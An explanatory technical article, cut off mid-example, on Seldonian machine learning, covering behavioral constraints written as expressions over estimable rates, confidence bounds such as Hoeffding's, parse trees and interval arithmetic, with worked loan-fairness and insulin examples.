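# Writing behavioral constraints as expressions over measurable quantities and bounding them with confidence intervals

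## What does a learner have to show before it may return a model under a behavioral constraint?

A machine learning algorithm fits a model to data by searching a large set of possible models for one that scores well on some objective. A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, for example, might use past cases to find a model with a high share of correct predictions. People who use a model usually have other requirements too. The bank may need to approve men and women at similar rates, and a doctor may insist that an update to an insulin pump cause no more episodes of low blood sugar than the old settings did.

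A behavioral constraint states a requirement in a form that software can check. The user writes an inequality over quantities that can be estimated from data, for example that the approval rates of two groups differ by at most 0.2, and sets an acceptable probability of breaking it. Because a sample gives only estimates of these rates, the software computes a confidence interval for each and uses the intervals to work out how large the difference could be.

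Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues set out the general scheme in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019). They called algorithms of this type Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. They argued that ordinary machine learning leaves the user with two poor options. The user can restrict the set of models in advance, which requires knowing which models misbehave, or add a penalty to the objective, which requires knowing how large the penalty should be.

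A simulation in the same paper shows this difficulty even with linear regression. Thomas and colleagues simulated job applicants in two equally large groups, with average aptitudes of 1 and −1, and fitted linear regressions that predicted aptitude from résumé quality. Although the regression had no access to the applicants' group, it underrated the first group by about a third of a point and overrated the second by as much. This gap of 0.67 would remain even with unlimited data. Adding a penalty on the gap reduced it to 0.1 on average only when the penalty's weight was about 4.9. The researchers could find that weight because they had written the simulation, but a user with one data set could not. A limit on the gap itself, by contrast, is in units the user understands.

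### The requirement

Call the learning algorithm *a* and the data set *D*. The output, *a(D)*, is a model. The user supplies a constraint function *g*, which assigns every model a number that is above 0 exactly when the model behaves as the user forbids. For the bank, *g* is the absolute difference between the two approval rates, minus 0.2. The user also supplies a failure probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

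Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The only random quantity in the formula is the data set *D*. Any particular model either breaks the constraint or does not. If someone drew many complete data sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 100δ percent of the runs should return a model that breaks the constraint.

The safety requirement applies to the whole procedure that leads from data to model. Thomas and colleagues rejected two more obvious formulations. The first would require a given model to be safe with probability 1 − δ, but a given model is either safe or not, so that probability is 0 or 1. The second would let the algorithm return any model that the data support as safe with confidence 1 − δ. With many models to choose from, some will look safe by luck, and the chance of returning an unsafe one can be as high as δ times the number of models (or 1, if that is smaller).

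Sometimes *g* itself includes a probability, separate from δ. For a classifier that sorts tumors into benign and malignant, *g* might be the rate at which it misses malignant ones, minus 0.1%. The 0.1% limits the classifier's errors on patients, and δ limits how often training produces a classifier whose miss rate exceeds 0.1%. Hoag, Kostas and colleagues call δ the "confidence level" in *Seldonian Toolkit*, which describes software for this purpose, although a smaller δ means more confidence.

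Nobody can guarantee in general that undesirable behavior will never occur, as Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, an early version of the work. The framework also does not help with behavior that the user never thought to forbid.

### One pass through the algorithm

Many algorithms could meet the requirement. The simplest design has three steps, and the University of Massachusetts tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* walks through it in code.

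1. Split the data into candidate data and safety data. The regression algorithms in the *Science* paper put 20% into the first part and 80% into the second.
2. Use the candidate data to pick one model, the candidate. The search looks for a model that does well on the objective and that will probably pass the next step.
3. Use the safety data to compute a high-confidence upper bound on *g* for the candidate. If the bound is at most 0, return the candidate. If it is above 0, return No Solution Found.

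The third step is the safety test, and the guarantee depends only on it. Suppose the candidate is bad, meaning its true *g* is above 0. The algorithm returns it only if the upper bound is at or below 0, and so below the true value. A valid bound falls below the true value with probability at most δ. Returning a good candidate is not a failure, and No Solution Found counts as safe by definition. The requirement therefore holds even if the second step goes badly.

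This argument holds only if the safety data played no part in choosing the candidate. If an algorithm tried a thousand models on the safety data and kept the one with the lowest estimate of *g*, that estimate would be low partly by luck, and the bound would no longer hold at the stated probability. Estimates from the candidate data have this problem. When the objective and the constraint conflict, the search tends to be overconfident that its choice will pass the safety test. To compensate, the tutorial doubles the width of the interval when predicting the test's result, which it describes as a hack.

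The requirement limits how often a run returns a model that violates the constraint, but not the share of such models among those returned. If every candidate the search can find violates the constraint, a run at δ = 0.05 will end in No Solution Found at least 95% of the time, but every model it does return will violate the constraint. Thomas and colleagues note that *k* runs can have a total failure probability of up to *k*δ, so a user who keeps trying with new data after each refusal could reach 0.5 after ten attempts at δ = 0.05.

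An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would meet the requirement but be useless, so the search in the second step matters in practice. Returning No Solution Found does little harm when there is an existing method to fall back on. In the paper's simulated diabetes treatment, the algorithm kept the existing insulin policy until it had enough evidence that a new one would not increase low blood sugar, which took between one and five months of data. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not be viable where someone must make a decision and no earlier method exists. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate an existing one that a third party has trained.

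*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same data split, upper bound and refusal rule to training language models on human preferences.

### From a sample to an interval

The safety test requires an upper bound that is wrong with probability at most δ. This bound usually comes from a confidence interval, which is a range computed from a sample by a fixed procedure. Over repeated samples, ranges computed this way contain the true value at least a stated share of the time.

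For averages, the recipe with the fewest assumptions comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Take *n* independent values that all lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, their true mean is no further from the sample mean than

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

This distance is the half-width of the interval. The 2 inside the logarithm accounts for the estimate being either too high or too low, so someone who needs only an upper bound can replace it with a 1. For *n* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this reduces the half-width from 0.043 to 0.039. Halving the width takes four times as much data.

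Suppose a bank has trained a classifier that approves or refuses loans, and its safety data contain 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The classifier approves 620 of the men and 560 of the women, so the positive rates are 0.62 and 0.56. The bank sets δ = 0.05. Each man contributes a 1 or a 0, so the men's rate is an average of values between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence interval of 0.577 to 0.663 for the true rate.

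Suppose the bank required only that the rate for men be at most 0.65. Then *g* would be that rate minus 0.65, and its upper bound would be 0.663 − 0.65 = 0.013. Because this is above 0, the learner would return No Solution Found, even though the estimate of 0.62 is within the limit. With 4,000 men and the same estimate, the half-width would shrink to 0.021 and the model would pass.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution within the range, but this generality makes its intervals wide. Most researchers outside this field would use an interval based on Student's *t*, which accounts for how much the values vary. For the bank's men, its half-width is 0.030. This interval treats the sample mean as normally distributed, which, as *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) notes, is strictly true at a finite sample size only if the data are normal. The usual advice, which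 *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) repeats, is to have at least 30 samples. But Chen (2008), in *Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, warns that for data heavily skewed toward one extreme, the error of a normal approximation can be intolerable even in very large samples.

A *t* interval can miss the true rate far more often than it should when an event is rare, and people who write behavioral constraints often care about rare events. If a model makes some grave error once in 1,000 cases, a sample of 1,000 will contain no such error about 37% of the time. The measured variation is then 0, so the *t* interval shrinks to the single point 0 and misses the true rate. A 95% *t* interval therefore contains the true rate at most 63% of the time in this case.

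Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions of this sort. They still recommend such algorithms for most purposes because they need less data. In the simulation with job applicants, with a limit of 0.1 on the gap and δ = 0.05, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 applicants to return a model more often than not, while the version with Student's *t* needed around 10,000. Over 200 trials, the Hoeffding version never returned a model that broke the limit, and the Student's *t* version did so less than 5% of the time. The simulated aptitudes were normally distributed, which suits Student's *t* best, so a test on real data is more informative. When the same researchers predicted which of 43,303 Brazilian students would earn good grades, under five definitions of fairness in turn, both kinds of algorithm kept their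 failure rates below 5%.

### New data from the same distribution

Everything so far assumes that the model will be used on cases from the same distribution as the safety data. The guarantee covers people the bank has never seen, but not a changed population. Thomas and colleagues left that problem to future work.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) describes a hospital whose model met a fairness criterion on data from 2019, after which a disease became more common in one demographic group. Whether the old result still applies depends on what the constraint measures. The bank's classifier might approve 80% of the women who would repay and 30% of those who would not. If 52% of women would repay, its positive rate for women is 0.56, as in the safety data. If a recession cuts that share to 20%, the rate falls to 0.40 and the gap with the men's rate grows from 0.06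 to 0.22, past the limit of 0.2, although the classifier has not changed. A constraint on the error rates among people with the same true outcome would still hold, because the 80% and the 30% have not changed.

An algorithm can account for some shifts if the user knows enough about them beforehand. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian variant by Giguere and colleagues for cases where the proportions of demographic groups will change. The user supplies the new proportions, or ranges for them, and the algorithm uses them to compute the upper bound before deciding whether to return the model.

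### When *g* is not one average

The check on the men's approval rate was easy because *g* was one average minus a constant. The bank's real constraint involves the absolute difference between two averages, one for each group. The plain estimate of *g* is |0.62 − 0.56| − 0.2 = −0.14, which is below zero, but Hoeffding's inequality can't bound *g* directly because it applies to an average of independent values, and the absolute difference between two rates is not an average of this kind. The estimate is also biased. If men and women had the same true rate, their sample rates would still almost never match exactly, so the estimated gap would be too large on average.

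For their regression algorithm, Thomas and colleagues worked out the bound on *g* by hand. They paired each person from one group with a person from the other, averaged the differences, and bounded that average from above and below. Each new *g* needs its own method of this kind, and one may not exist. For example, a common test of discrimination in hiring divides one group's rate by the other's, and the researchers had no unbiased estimate of that ratio to use in their inequalities. Users want to write constraints with differences, ratios and maxima of many rates, but the statistical tools give an interval for only one average at a time. The learner therefore needs a way to combine those intervals into an upper bound on *g*.

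## How is an undesirable behavior written as an expression?

### One average and a limit

The first Seldonian algorithms avoided having to combine intervals by allowing only constraints with a single average in them. Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts, writes their constraint functions as

g = E[H | C] − τ

Here E stands for expected value, the average over the whole population from which the data come. H is a quantity that the software can compute for each case, C is a condition that picks out the cases to average over, and τ is the limit. Suppose the bank wants to limit its classifier's false-positive rate for women, which is the share it approves among women who would not repay. H is then the prediction (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), C selects the women who did not repay, and τ might be 0.2. Thomas and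 colleagues' earlier algorithms, for digital marketing, were even narrower and enforced one fixed constraint, that the expected reward must go up.

The form can also limit the difference between two rates, using one constraint for each direction, if the software pairs men with women, as Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithm did. Giguere objects that pairing makes much poorer use of the data. With 1,000 men and 200 women, for example, only 200 pairs can be formed and 800 men go unused.

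Ratios are harder to estimate. People often apply the US labor law principle of disparate impact as a rule that one group's positive rate must be at least 80% of another's. For yes-or-no decisions, no formula can estimate such a ratio without bias from a fixed number of people. If the true rate in the denominator is *p*, a particular sample of *n* people from that group with *k* approvals has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n − k). The average of any estimate over all possible samples is therefore a polynomial in *p*, but the ratio contains 1/*p*, which is not a polynomial.

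A user who is good at algebra can get around this. One rate divided by another is at least 0.8 exactly when the first minus 0.8 times the second is at least 0, provided the second is above 0. Pairing gives an unbiased estimate of that difference. Giguere's claim that the older form cannot represent disparate impact is therefore true of the ratio as written, but two constraints without a ratio forbid the same models. Someone has to find such a rewriting for every new definition, though, and Hoag and colleagues point out that the doctors and hiring managers who know what counts as unsafe or unfair are usually not the people who build the software.

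### Several averages in one expression

Giguere replaced the single expected value with a function of several:

g = f(φ₁, ..., φₖ), where each φⱼ = E[hⱼ | cⱼ]

Each φ is a base variable, with its own quantity *h* to average and its own condition *c*. The function *f* can combine the base variables using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, negation, absolute value, minimum and maximum, nested to any depth. Subtracting τ from one base variable gives the older form. For the 80% rule, φ₁ and φ₂ are the positive rates of the two groups, and *f* is 0.8 − min(φ₁/φ₂, φ₂/φ₁). The minimum is the smaller of the two ratios, so the rule protects both groups.

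This way, only the base variables need statistical estimation. Each is an average, so an ordinary confidence interval works, and *f* is plain arithmetic, so fixed rules can turn their intervals into an interval for *f*.

The user types *g* as text, and the software converts it with two grammars, which are sets of rules that determine which strings are valid and how they break into parts. Giguere's expression grammar handles *f*. It treats each expected value as a single unparsed block of text and groups products and quotients before sums, so 0.8 − a/b means 0.8 − (a/b).

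His parameter grammar defines what can go inside the brackets of an expected value. The user can do arithmetic on the variables of each case, such as Y for the true label and Yp for the predicted one, compare them, and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so E[Yp = Y] is the classifier's accuracy. Multiplying inside the brackets usually gives a different result from multiplying outside them, because E[A * B] averages the products from each case, while E[A] * E[B] multiplies two averages.

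In this notation the bank would write its constraint as `|E[Yp | M=1] - E[Yp | F=1]| - 0.2`, where column M holds a 1 for every man and column F a 1 for every woman. The software builds the tree from the inside out:

1. It stores the text of each expected value as a leaf.
2. The minus sign between the two becomes a node with both leaves below it.
3. The bars around the difference become an absolute-value node above that.
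4. The last minus sign becomes the top of the tree, with the absolute value on one side and the constant 0.2 on the other.
5. The parameter grammar then splits each stored text into Yp, the quantity to average, and M=1 or F=1, the condition.

```
subtract
├── absolute value
│   └── subtract
│       ├── E[Yp | M=1]
│       └── E[Yp | F=1]
└── 0.2
```

To estimate *g*, the software starts at the leaves. It averages the predictions for the 1,000 rows of the safety data where M is 1 and gets 0.62. The same average for women is 0.56. Moving up the tree, it takes the difference, 0.06, then the absolute value, which is also 0.06, and subtracts 0.2 to get −0.14, the plain estimate from before. If a leaf contains a variable the software does not know, the user gets an error message.

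### Constraint strings in the Seldonian Engine

The Seldonian Engine, the core library of the Seldonian Toolkit, uses shorter strings because it has built-in names, called measure functions, for common base variables. PR is the positive rate, FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR is the false-negative rate, which is the share of truly positive cases that the model labels negative. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, a constraint string can combine measure functions with constants, the four arithmetic operations, and the functions min, max, abs and exp. A developer has to write code to define any other quantity, and that code can also give the new base variable its own kind of bound.

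Estimating PR requires only the model's predictions, but estimating FPR and FNR also requires the true outcomes, which are sometimes unavailable. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

To restrict a measure function to a subgroup, the user adds a bar and a list of columns. `(PR | [M])` is the positive rate for men. `(FPR | [F,R1])` is the false-positive rate for people who are both female and in race class 1, where R1 is another column of zeros and ones. FPR is already conditioned on a negative true label, so this base variable is E[Yp | Y=0, F=1, R1=1]. Limiting the rate for all women and for everyone in race class 1 would not guarantee the same limit for women in race class 1, because both averages can be low even when the rate in the overlap is high.

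Each condition also shrinks the sample. If a fifth of the 1,000 women in the bank's safety data belong to race class 1, and half of those did not repay, only 100 people remain. The half-width of Hoeffding's interval, at δ = 0.05, then grows from 0.043 to 0.14. The documented syntax accepts conditions only as a list of columns, and a person must meet all of them to be counted, so getting a rate for applicants over 60 would require adding a column that marks them.

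The Engine accepts a constraint with or without an inequality sign, so `Mean_Squared_Error <= 4.0` and `Mean_Squared_Error - 4.0` are the same constraint. The user may also write the limit first, as in `4.0 >= Mean_Squared_Error`. A behavioral constraint requires *g* to be at most 0, so all three forms give the same *g* once the terms are moved to one side. Strict inequalities, equals signs and strings with two inequalities cause an error.

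### Five definitions of fairness

In an experiment with Brazilian students, Thomas and colleagues tested five definitions of fairness separately, each with δ = 0.05. The classifier used nine entrance exams to predict whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0, so a positive prediction was favorable. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial E* gives the constraint strings.

- Disparate impact: `min((PR | [M])/(PR | [F]),(PR | [F])/(PR | [M])) >= 0.8`. The group with the lower positive rate must have at least 80% of the other group's rate.
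- Demographic parity: `abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.2`. The two positive rates may differ by at most 20 percentage points.
- Equalized odds: `abs((FNR | [M]) - (FNR | [F])) + abs((FPR | [M]) - (FPR | [F])) <= 0.35`. The gap in false-negative rates and the gap in false-positive rates may add up to at most 35 points.
- Equal opportunity: `abs((FNR | [M]) - (FNR | [F])) <= 0.2`. Among students who did earn high grades, the model may overlook one sex more often than the other by at most 20 points.
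- Predictive equality: `abs((FPR | [M]) - (FPR | [F])) <= 0.2`. Among students who did not earn high grades, the model may wrongly favor one sex by at most 20 points.

Disparate impact with a ratio threshold of 0.8 is stricter than demographic parity with a gap threshold of 0.2. If *p* is the higher of the two groups' favorable-outcome rates, the disparate impact constraint allows a gap of at most 0.2 × *p*, which is never more than 0.2. For example, a classifier that gives the favorable outcome to 4% of men and 2% of women satisfies demographic parity, with a gap of 0.02, but violates the disparate impact constraint, with a ratio of 0.5.

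The ratio also depends on which outcome the data set codes as 1. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D* trains a model on German credit records in which 1 means a high credit risk, so PR is the share of people the model considers bad risks. The tutorial's limit on the ratio is 0.9. The bank approves 62% of men and 56% of women, a ratio of 0.90, so the plain estimate just satisfies that limit. If 1 means refusal instead, the rates are 38% and 44% and the ratio drops to 0.86, although the gap between the rates is still 0.06.

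Equalized odds shows how the form of an expression determines what it forbids. Its string limits the sum of the false-negative and false-positive gaps. A model with a false-negative gap of 0.30 and a false-positive gap of 0.02 satisfies this limit, although it breaks the equal opportunity limit by a wide margin. A model with both gaps at 0.18 violates the limit on the sum, even though the gaps are within the equal opportunity and predictive equality limits. To limit each gap to 0.2, a user can write one string, `max(abs((FNR | [M]) - (FNR | [F])), abs((FPR | [M]) - (FPR | [F]))) <= 0.2`, with δ = 0.05 for the pair. Two separate strings with δ = 0.05 each would set the same limits, but the chance of the learner returning a model that breaks at least one could be as high as 0.10.

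The software cannot detect a string that is valid but wrong. For example, Giguere's dissertation defines equal opportunity in words as similar false-negative rates, but its formula compares false-positive rates. Its formula for predictive equality compares false-negative rates when it should compare false-positive rates. Both formulas would parse, and a learner that used them would give a sound guarantee for the wrong requirement.

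### Regression and reinforcement learning

Regression models predict a number, so their constraints usually concern the size of the errors. The string `Mean_Squared_Error <= 4.0` limits the average squared error to 4, or a typical error of about 2 in the units of the prediction. A constraint can also express a fairness requirement by comparing errors between subgroups. Hoag and colleagues describe a model of house prices that must be similarly accurate in two zip codes, perhaps because the zip codes correlate with residents' race. A user could write this as `abs((Mean_Squared_Error | [Z1]) - (Mean_Squared_Error | [Z2]))`, followed by `<=` and a limit.

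In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The usual base variable is the policy's expected return, the average total reward it earns. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* on diabetes treatment tunes the formula that sets a simulated patient's insulin dose before meals. Its constraint string is `J_pi_new_US_[1] >= -5.4`. `J_pi_new` is the expected return of the new policy, and `US` refers to a method for estimating it from days recorded under the old policy. The suffix `[1]` selects a second reward that penalizes only low blood sugar and is separate from the one the learner maximizes.

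That reward is 0 when blood glucose is at or above 108 mg/dL, and below that the penalty grows with the fifth power of the shortfall. The day's score is the average over all readings. A day spent entirely at about 57 mg/dL scores −5.4. A day with just under a fifth of the readings at the simulator's minimum of 36 and the rest at 108 or higher gets the same score. The constraint limits this average penalty, so a doctor who cares about the number of severe episodes would need a different reward.

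The −5.4 is the average score of the initial dose settings over 5,000 simulated days. The actual requirement is that the new policy score at least as well as the old one. Both scores are unknown, and the string replaces the old policy's score with a constant. This does little harm in a simulation, but 5,000 days is almost 14 years of one patient's life. An average from a few months of records would be uncertain, and the bound on *g* would ignore that uncertainty because a constant has no confidence interval.

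### What the language cannot express

Some harms are easy to recognize but hard to define. Hoag and colleagues give the example of a chess robot that broke a child's finger, and note that a user without special training could hardly write a mathematical expression forbidding this. They think the toolkit should still let users rule out such behavior, but a constraint string requires a number for every case.

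People can supply that number by judging cases. If someone marks each recorded game as harmful or not, the average of the marks is a base variable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses a similar method for language models. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate cost model learns from these comparisons to score each response's harmfulness. The constraint function is the expected cost of the language model's responses minus a tolerance τ, so it has one base variable and fits the older form.

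The resulting guarantee applies to the score, and it applies to harm only as far as the cost model measures harm accurately. The tolerance is also hard to interpret, because the cost model's training objective depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding the same number to every score would leave the objective unchanged but could change a model's classification from safe to unsafe. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, included training terms that pushed the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down. The newer work dropped these terms, and the comparisons alone don't determine what a cost of 0 means.

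Users can also write a limit that no finite sample can confirm, such as `FNR <= 0`. Hoeffding's bound on the rate is above 0 even when the sample contains no errors, so the learner would always return No Solution Found. The Student's *t* interval shrinks to 0 for an error-free sample, so the model would pass without justification.

The other gap that Giguere identifies is nesting. An expected value in his language cannot contain another expected value. His example is a constraint on the variance of some quantity *f*(Z), computed for each case Z:

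E[(f(Z) − E[f(Z)])²]

The inner average sits inside the outer one, and neither grammar has a rule for that. The example is weaker than it looks, however. Expanding the square gives E[f²] − 2E[f]·E[f] + E[f]², because the inner average is a constant and can move outside. This simplifies to

E[f²] − E[f]²

which contains two separate base variables, E[f * f] and E[f]. Giguere's parameter grammar allows the product inside the brackets, and his expression grammar allows the square of an average outside them, so a user can write a limit on variance in his language after all. The Engine may need no new code for at least one variance, since the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Engine documentation* lists functions for both the mean squared error and the mean error. The variance of a regression model's errors is the mean squared error minus the square of the mean error.

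The same trick works whenever the inner average appears only in sums and products, because these can be multiplied out. It fails for the average distance from the mean, E[|f(Z) − E[f(Z)]|], because the absolute value prevents this expansion. It also fails for the share of patients who wait longer than the average patient. In that case, a user could estimate the average wait from the candidate data, say 42 minutes, and limit the share of patients who wait longer than that. This requirement is slightly different, but a user can test it on the safety data.

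Giguere also considers the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst few percent of outcomes. He thinks the language can represent it but that it would be better to treat it as a special case with confidence intervals designed for it. The Engine now includes a base variable of this kind.

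## How do intervals on the parts become a bound on the whole?

The bank's software can compute a confidence interval for each positive rate, and it stores the constraint as a parse tree with those rates at the leaves. To get an interval for *g*, it works up from the leaves, combining intervals instead of numbers at each node. Numerical analysts developed the rules for this to track rounding errors and uncertain inputs. *InTAct* (2025), a paper on training neural networks on a series of tasks, credits the modern form of these rules to Ramon Moore and states that each rule's output interval must contain every result the operation can produce from numbers inside the input intervals.

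### The rules

Suppose *x* lies between *a* and *b*, and *y* lies between *c* and *d*.

| Operation | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| −x | −b | −a |
| x + y | a + c | b + d |
| x − y | a − d | b − c |
| x · y | smallest of ac, ad, bc, bd | largest of ac, ad, bc, bd |
| x / y, if 0 is outside y's interval | smallest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d | largest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d |
| abs(x), if a ≥ 0 | a | b |
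| abs(x), if b ≤ 0 | −b | −a |
| abs(x), if a < 0 < b | 0 | larger of −a and b |
| min(x, y) | smaller of a and c | smaller of b and d |
| max(x, y) | larger of a and c | larger of b and d |

Most of these follow from whether the result rises or falls as each input rises. A sum grows with both inputs, so it is smallest when both are at their lower ends and largest when both are at their upper ends. The minimum and the maximum never fall when an input rises, so the same holds for them. The difference *x* − *y* grows with *x* and shrinks as *y* grows, so its largest value is *b* − *c*.

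Products are less simple because multiplying by a negative number swaps the lower and upper ends of an interval. If *y* is fixed, *x* · *y* is a straight line in *x*, so its extremes over an interval are at the two ends. The same is true with *x* fixed, so *x* · *y* has its extremes among the four products of the ends. For *x* between −1 and 2 and *y* between 3 and 5, these are −3, −5, 6 and 10, so *x* · *y* lies between −5 and 10. The quotient *x*/*y* is the product of *x* and 1/*y*. If 0 is outside the interval for *y*, 1/*y* lies between 1/*d* and 1/*c*, which gives the four quotients in the table.

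The absolute value needs three cases because it makes negative numbers positive. UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial page that works through the constraint |MSE_Male − MSE_Female| − 1, describes this step as cutting off the negative values. That gives the right result in its example, where the interval extends further above zero than below it. For an interval from −0.3 to 0.1, however, the absolute value can be as large as 0.3, and cutting off the negative part would leave an upper end of 0.1.

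Giguere prints the same rules with two errors. For *x* in [*a*, *b*] and *y* in [*c*, *d*], his rule for *x*/*y* has *a*/*b* where it should have *a*/*c*. The bound still holds for a ratio of two positive rates, whose extremes are *a*/*d* and *b*/*c*, but it can fail when the numerator is negative. If *x* is between −2 and −1 and *y* is between 0.5 and 1, the quotient can be as low as −4, but the printed rule gives a lower bound of −2. His last case for the absolute value has *b* ≥ 0 where it should have *b* ≤ 0, so no case covers an interval that is entirely negative.

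### Why the bound holds

The safety test relies on the fact that if the true value of every base variable lies in its interval, the true value of *g* lies in the interval at the root. The proof works up the tree from the base variables to the root.

1. At a leaf, the true value of a base variable lies in its interval by assumption. A constant such as 0.2 gets the interval from 0.2 to 0.2.
2. At an inner node, suppose the true value of each child lies in that child's interval. The rule's output contains every result that numbers from those intervals can give, and the true values are among those numbers. The node's true value therefore lies in its own interval.
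3. Repeating step 2 from the bottom of the tree to the top reaches the root, where the true value is *g*.

*An Auto-validating Rejection Sampler* proves the fact in this way for formulas built from the four arithmetic operations, as long as no step divides by 0. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007) presents a library for PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The library has a separate lemma for each operation, and the one for quotients also requires that 0 lie outside the denominator's interval.

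Probability enters the calculation only at the leaves. The root interval can miss *g* only if at least one leaf interval misses its base variable. If the probability of such a miss is at most δ, the upper bound on *g* is too low with probability at most δ, as the safety test requires. The propagation adds no approximation except rounding errors, which are tiny next to a half-width of 0.05.

The estimates at the leaves also need not be independent of each other. Suppose the bank compares the women's positive rate with everyone's, using `abs((PR | [F]) - PR) <= 0.1`. The same 1,000 women count toward both averages, so a sample with unusually creditworthy women would push both estimates up. This dependence would affect a calculation of the difference's spread from the spreads of the two estimates, but it doesn't affect the proof, which depends only on whether each interval contains its own true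 value. The cases within each leaf must still be independent, because Hoeffding's inequality requires it.

### The bank's two constraints

In the bank's safety data the positive rate is 0.62 for 1,000 men and 0.56 for 1,000 women. Because the two rates share the δ of 0.05, each interval has a half-width of 0.0468 instead of the 0.043 that a single rate would get. For demographic parity with a limit of 0.2, the tree then looks like this:

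```
subtract (= g)              [-0.2000, -0.0464]
├── absolute value          [ 0.0000,  0.1536]
│   └── subtract            [-0.0336,  0.1536]
│       ├── (PR | [M])      [ 0.5732,  0.6668]
│       └── (PR | [F])      [ 0.5132,  0.6068]
└── 0.2                     [ 0.2000,  0.2000]
```

The gap is widest when the men's rate is at the top of its interval and the women's is at the bottom, which gives 0.6668 − 0.5132 = 0.1536. The women's rate could exceed the men's by at most 0.0336. The gap is therefore at most 0.1536, so the upper bound on *g* is below 0 and the learner returns the model.

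The same data fail the 80% rule:

```
subtract (= g)              [-0.2586,  0.0304]
├── 0.8                     [ 0.8000,  0.8000]
└── minimum                 [ 0.7696,  1.0586]
    ├── divide              [ 0.9446,  1.2993]
    │   ├── (PR | [M])      [ 0.5732,  0.6668]
    │   └── (PR | [F])      [ 0.5132,  0.6068]
    └── divide              [ 0.7696,  1.0586]
        ├── (PR | [F])      [ 0.5132,  0.6068]
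        └── (PR | [M])      [ 0.5732,  0.6668]
```

The estimated ratio of 0.90 is comfortably above 0.8. But the women's rate could be as low as 0.5132 while the men's is as high as 0.6668, so the software can guarantee only a ratio of 0.770. The upper end for *g* is 0.0304 and the learner returns No Solution Found. (The upper end of 1.0586 at the minimum is impossible, because a ratio and its reciprocal cannot both exceed 1. It appears because each rate occurs twice in the expression, and it doesn't affect the result here.)

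With the men's rate at 0.62, the 80% rule allows a gap of 0.124, while demographic parity allows 0.2. If the estimated rates stayed the same, passing demographic parity would take about 450 people of each sex, and passing the 80% rule would take about 1,750.

### Which ends the software needs

The safety test compares only the upper end of the root interval with 0, so Giguere's pseudocode returns only that end. The lower end could help explain why the algorithm refuses to return a model, and UMass lists the lack of such explanations as an open problem. If the lower end were above 0, we could be confident that the model breaks the constraint. The bank's interval for the 80% rule, from −0.2586 to 0.0304, contains 0, so 1,000 people of each sex are too few to decide.

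Since only one end of the root counts, the software may not need both ends of every leaf. It can find out which ones it needs by working down the tree, starting with the upper end at the root:

- A sum, minimum or maximum needs the same end of both children.
- A difference *x* − *y* needs the same end of *x* and the opposite end of *y*. A negation also needs the opposite end.
- An absolute value needs both ends of its child, because its upper end is the larger of −*a* and *b*.
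- A product or quotient needs both ends of both children, unless the software knows their signs. If both are positive, the upper end of *x*/*y* needs only the upper end of *x* and the lower end of *y*.

For a constraint of the form E − τ, the trace ends at the upper end of E's interval, because τ is a constant. A constraint that sets a minimum needs only the lower end. One of the Seldonian Toolkit's examples is `0.88 <= TPR`, where TPR is the true-positive rate, the share of truly positive cases that the model labels positive. The Engine treats this as 0.88 − TPR ≤ 0, and because TPR is subtracted, the upper bound on the expression uses the lower end of TPR's interval. The insulin constraint works the same way.

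An upper bound on `abs(A - B) - 0.2` requires the upper end of the absolute value, which requires both ends of the difference. The upper end of the difference comes from the upper end of A and the lower end of B, and its lower end comes from the lower end of A and the upper end of B. The bank therefore has to bound each rate on both sides, which takes four bounds. The 80% rule also needs four, because it requires the lower end of two ratios that are reciprocals of each other. Equalized odds has four base variables inside absolute values, so it needs eight.

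When only one end of an interval is needed, computing that end alone makes it tighter, because a one-sided bound lies closer to the estimate. Giguere's pseudocode still computes a two-sided interval for every leaf. The Engine automatically traces which ends are needed, according to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree*, the reference page for its trees. It records the result in two flags on each node, one for the lower end and one for the upper, as described in the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.Node*.

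A mistake in the trace should make the learner too cautious rather than unsafe. Leaves in the Seldonian Toolkit (*seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.BaseNode*) have a default interval from −∞ to ∞. That interval always contains the leaf's true value, so if the software leaves an end at its default, the bound on *g* can be too high but never too low.

### Dividing by an interval that contains 0

The quotient rule fails when the denominator's interval contains 0, which often happens when the group is small and the outcome is rare. Suppose the safety data contain only 100 men and the classifier approves 8 of them. At the same failure probability as before, the half-width is 0.148, so the men's interval runs from −0.068 to 0.228. The women's interval is still 0.5132 to 0.6068. Suppose also that the bank wants only the women's rate to be at least 80% of the men's, which it writes as `(PR | [F])/(PR |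 [M]) >= 0.8`.

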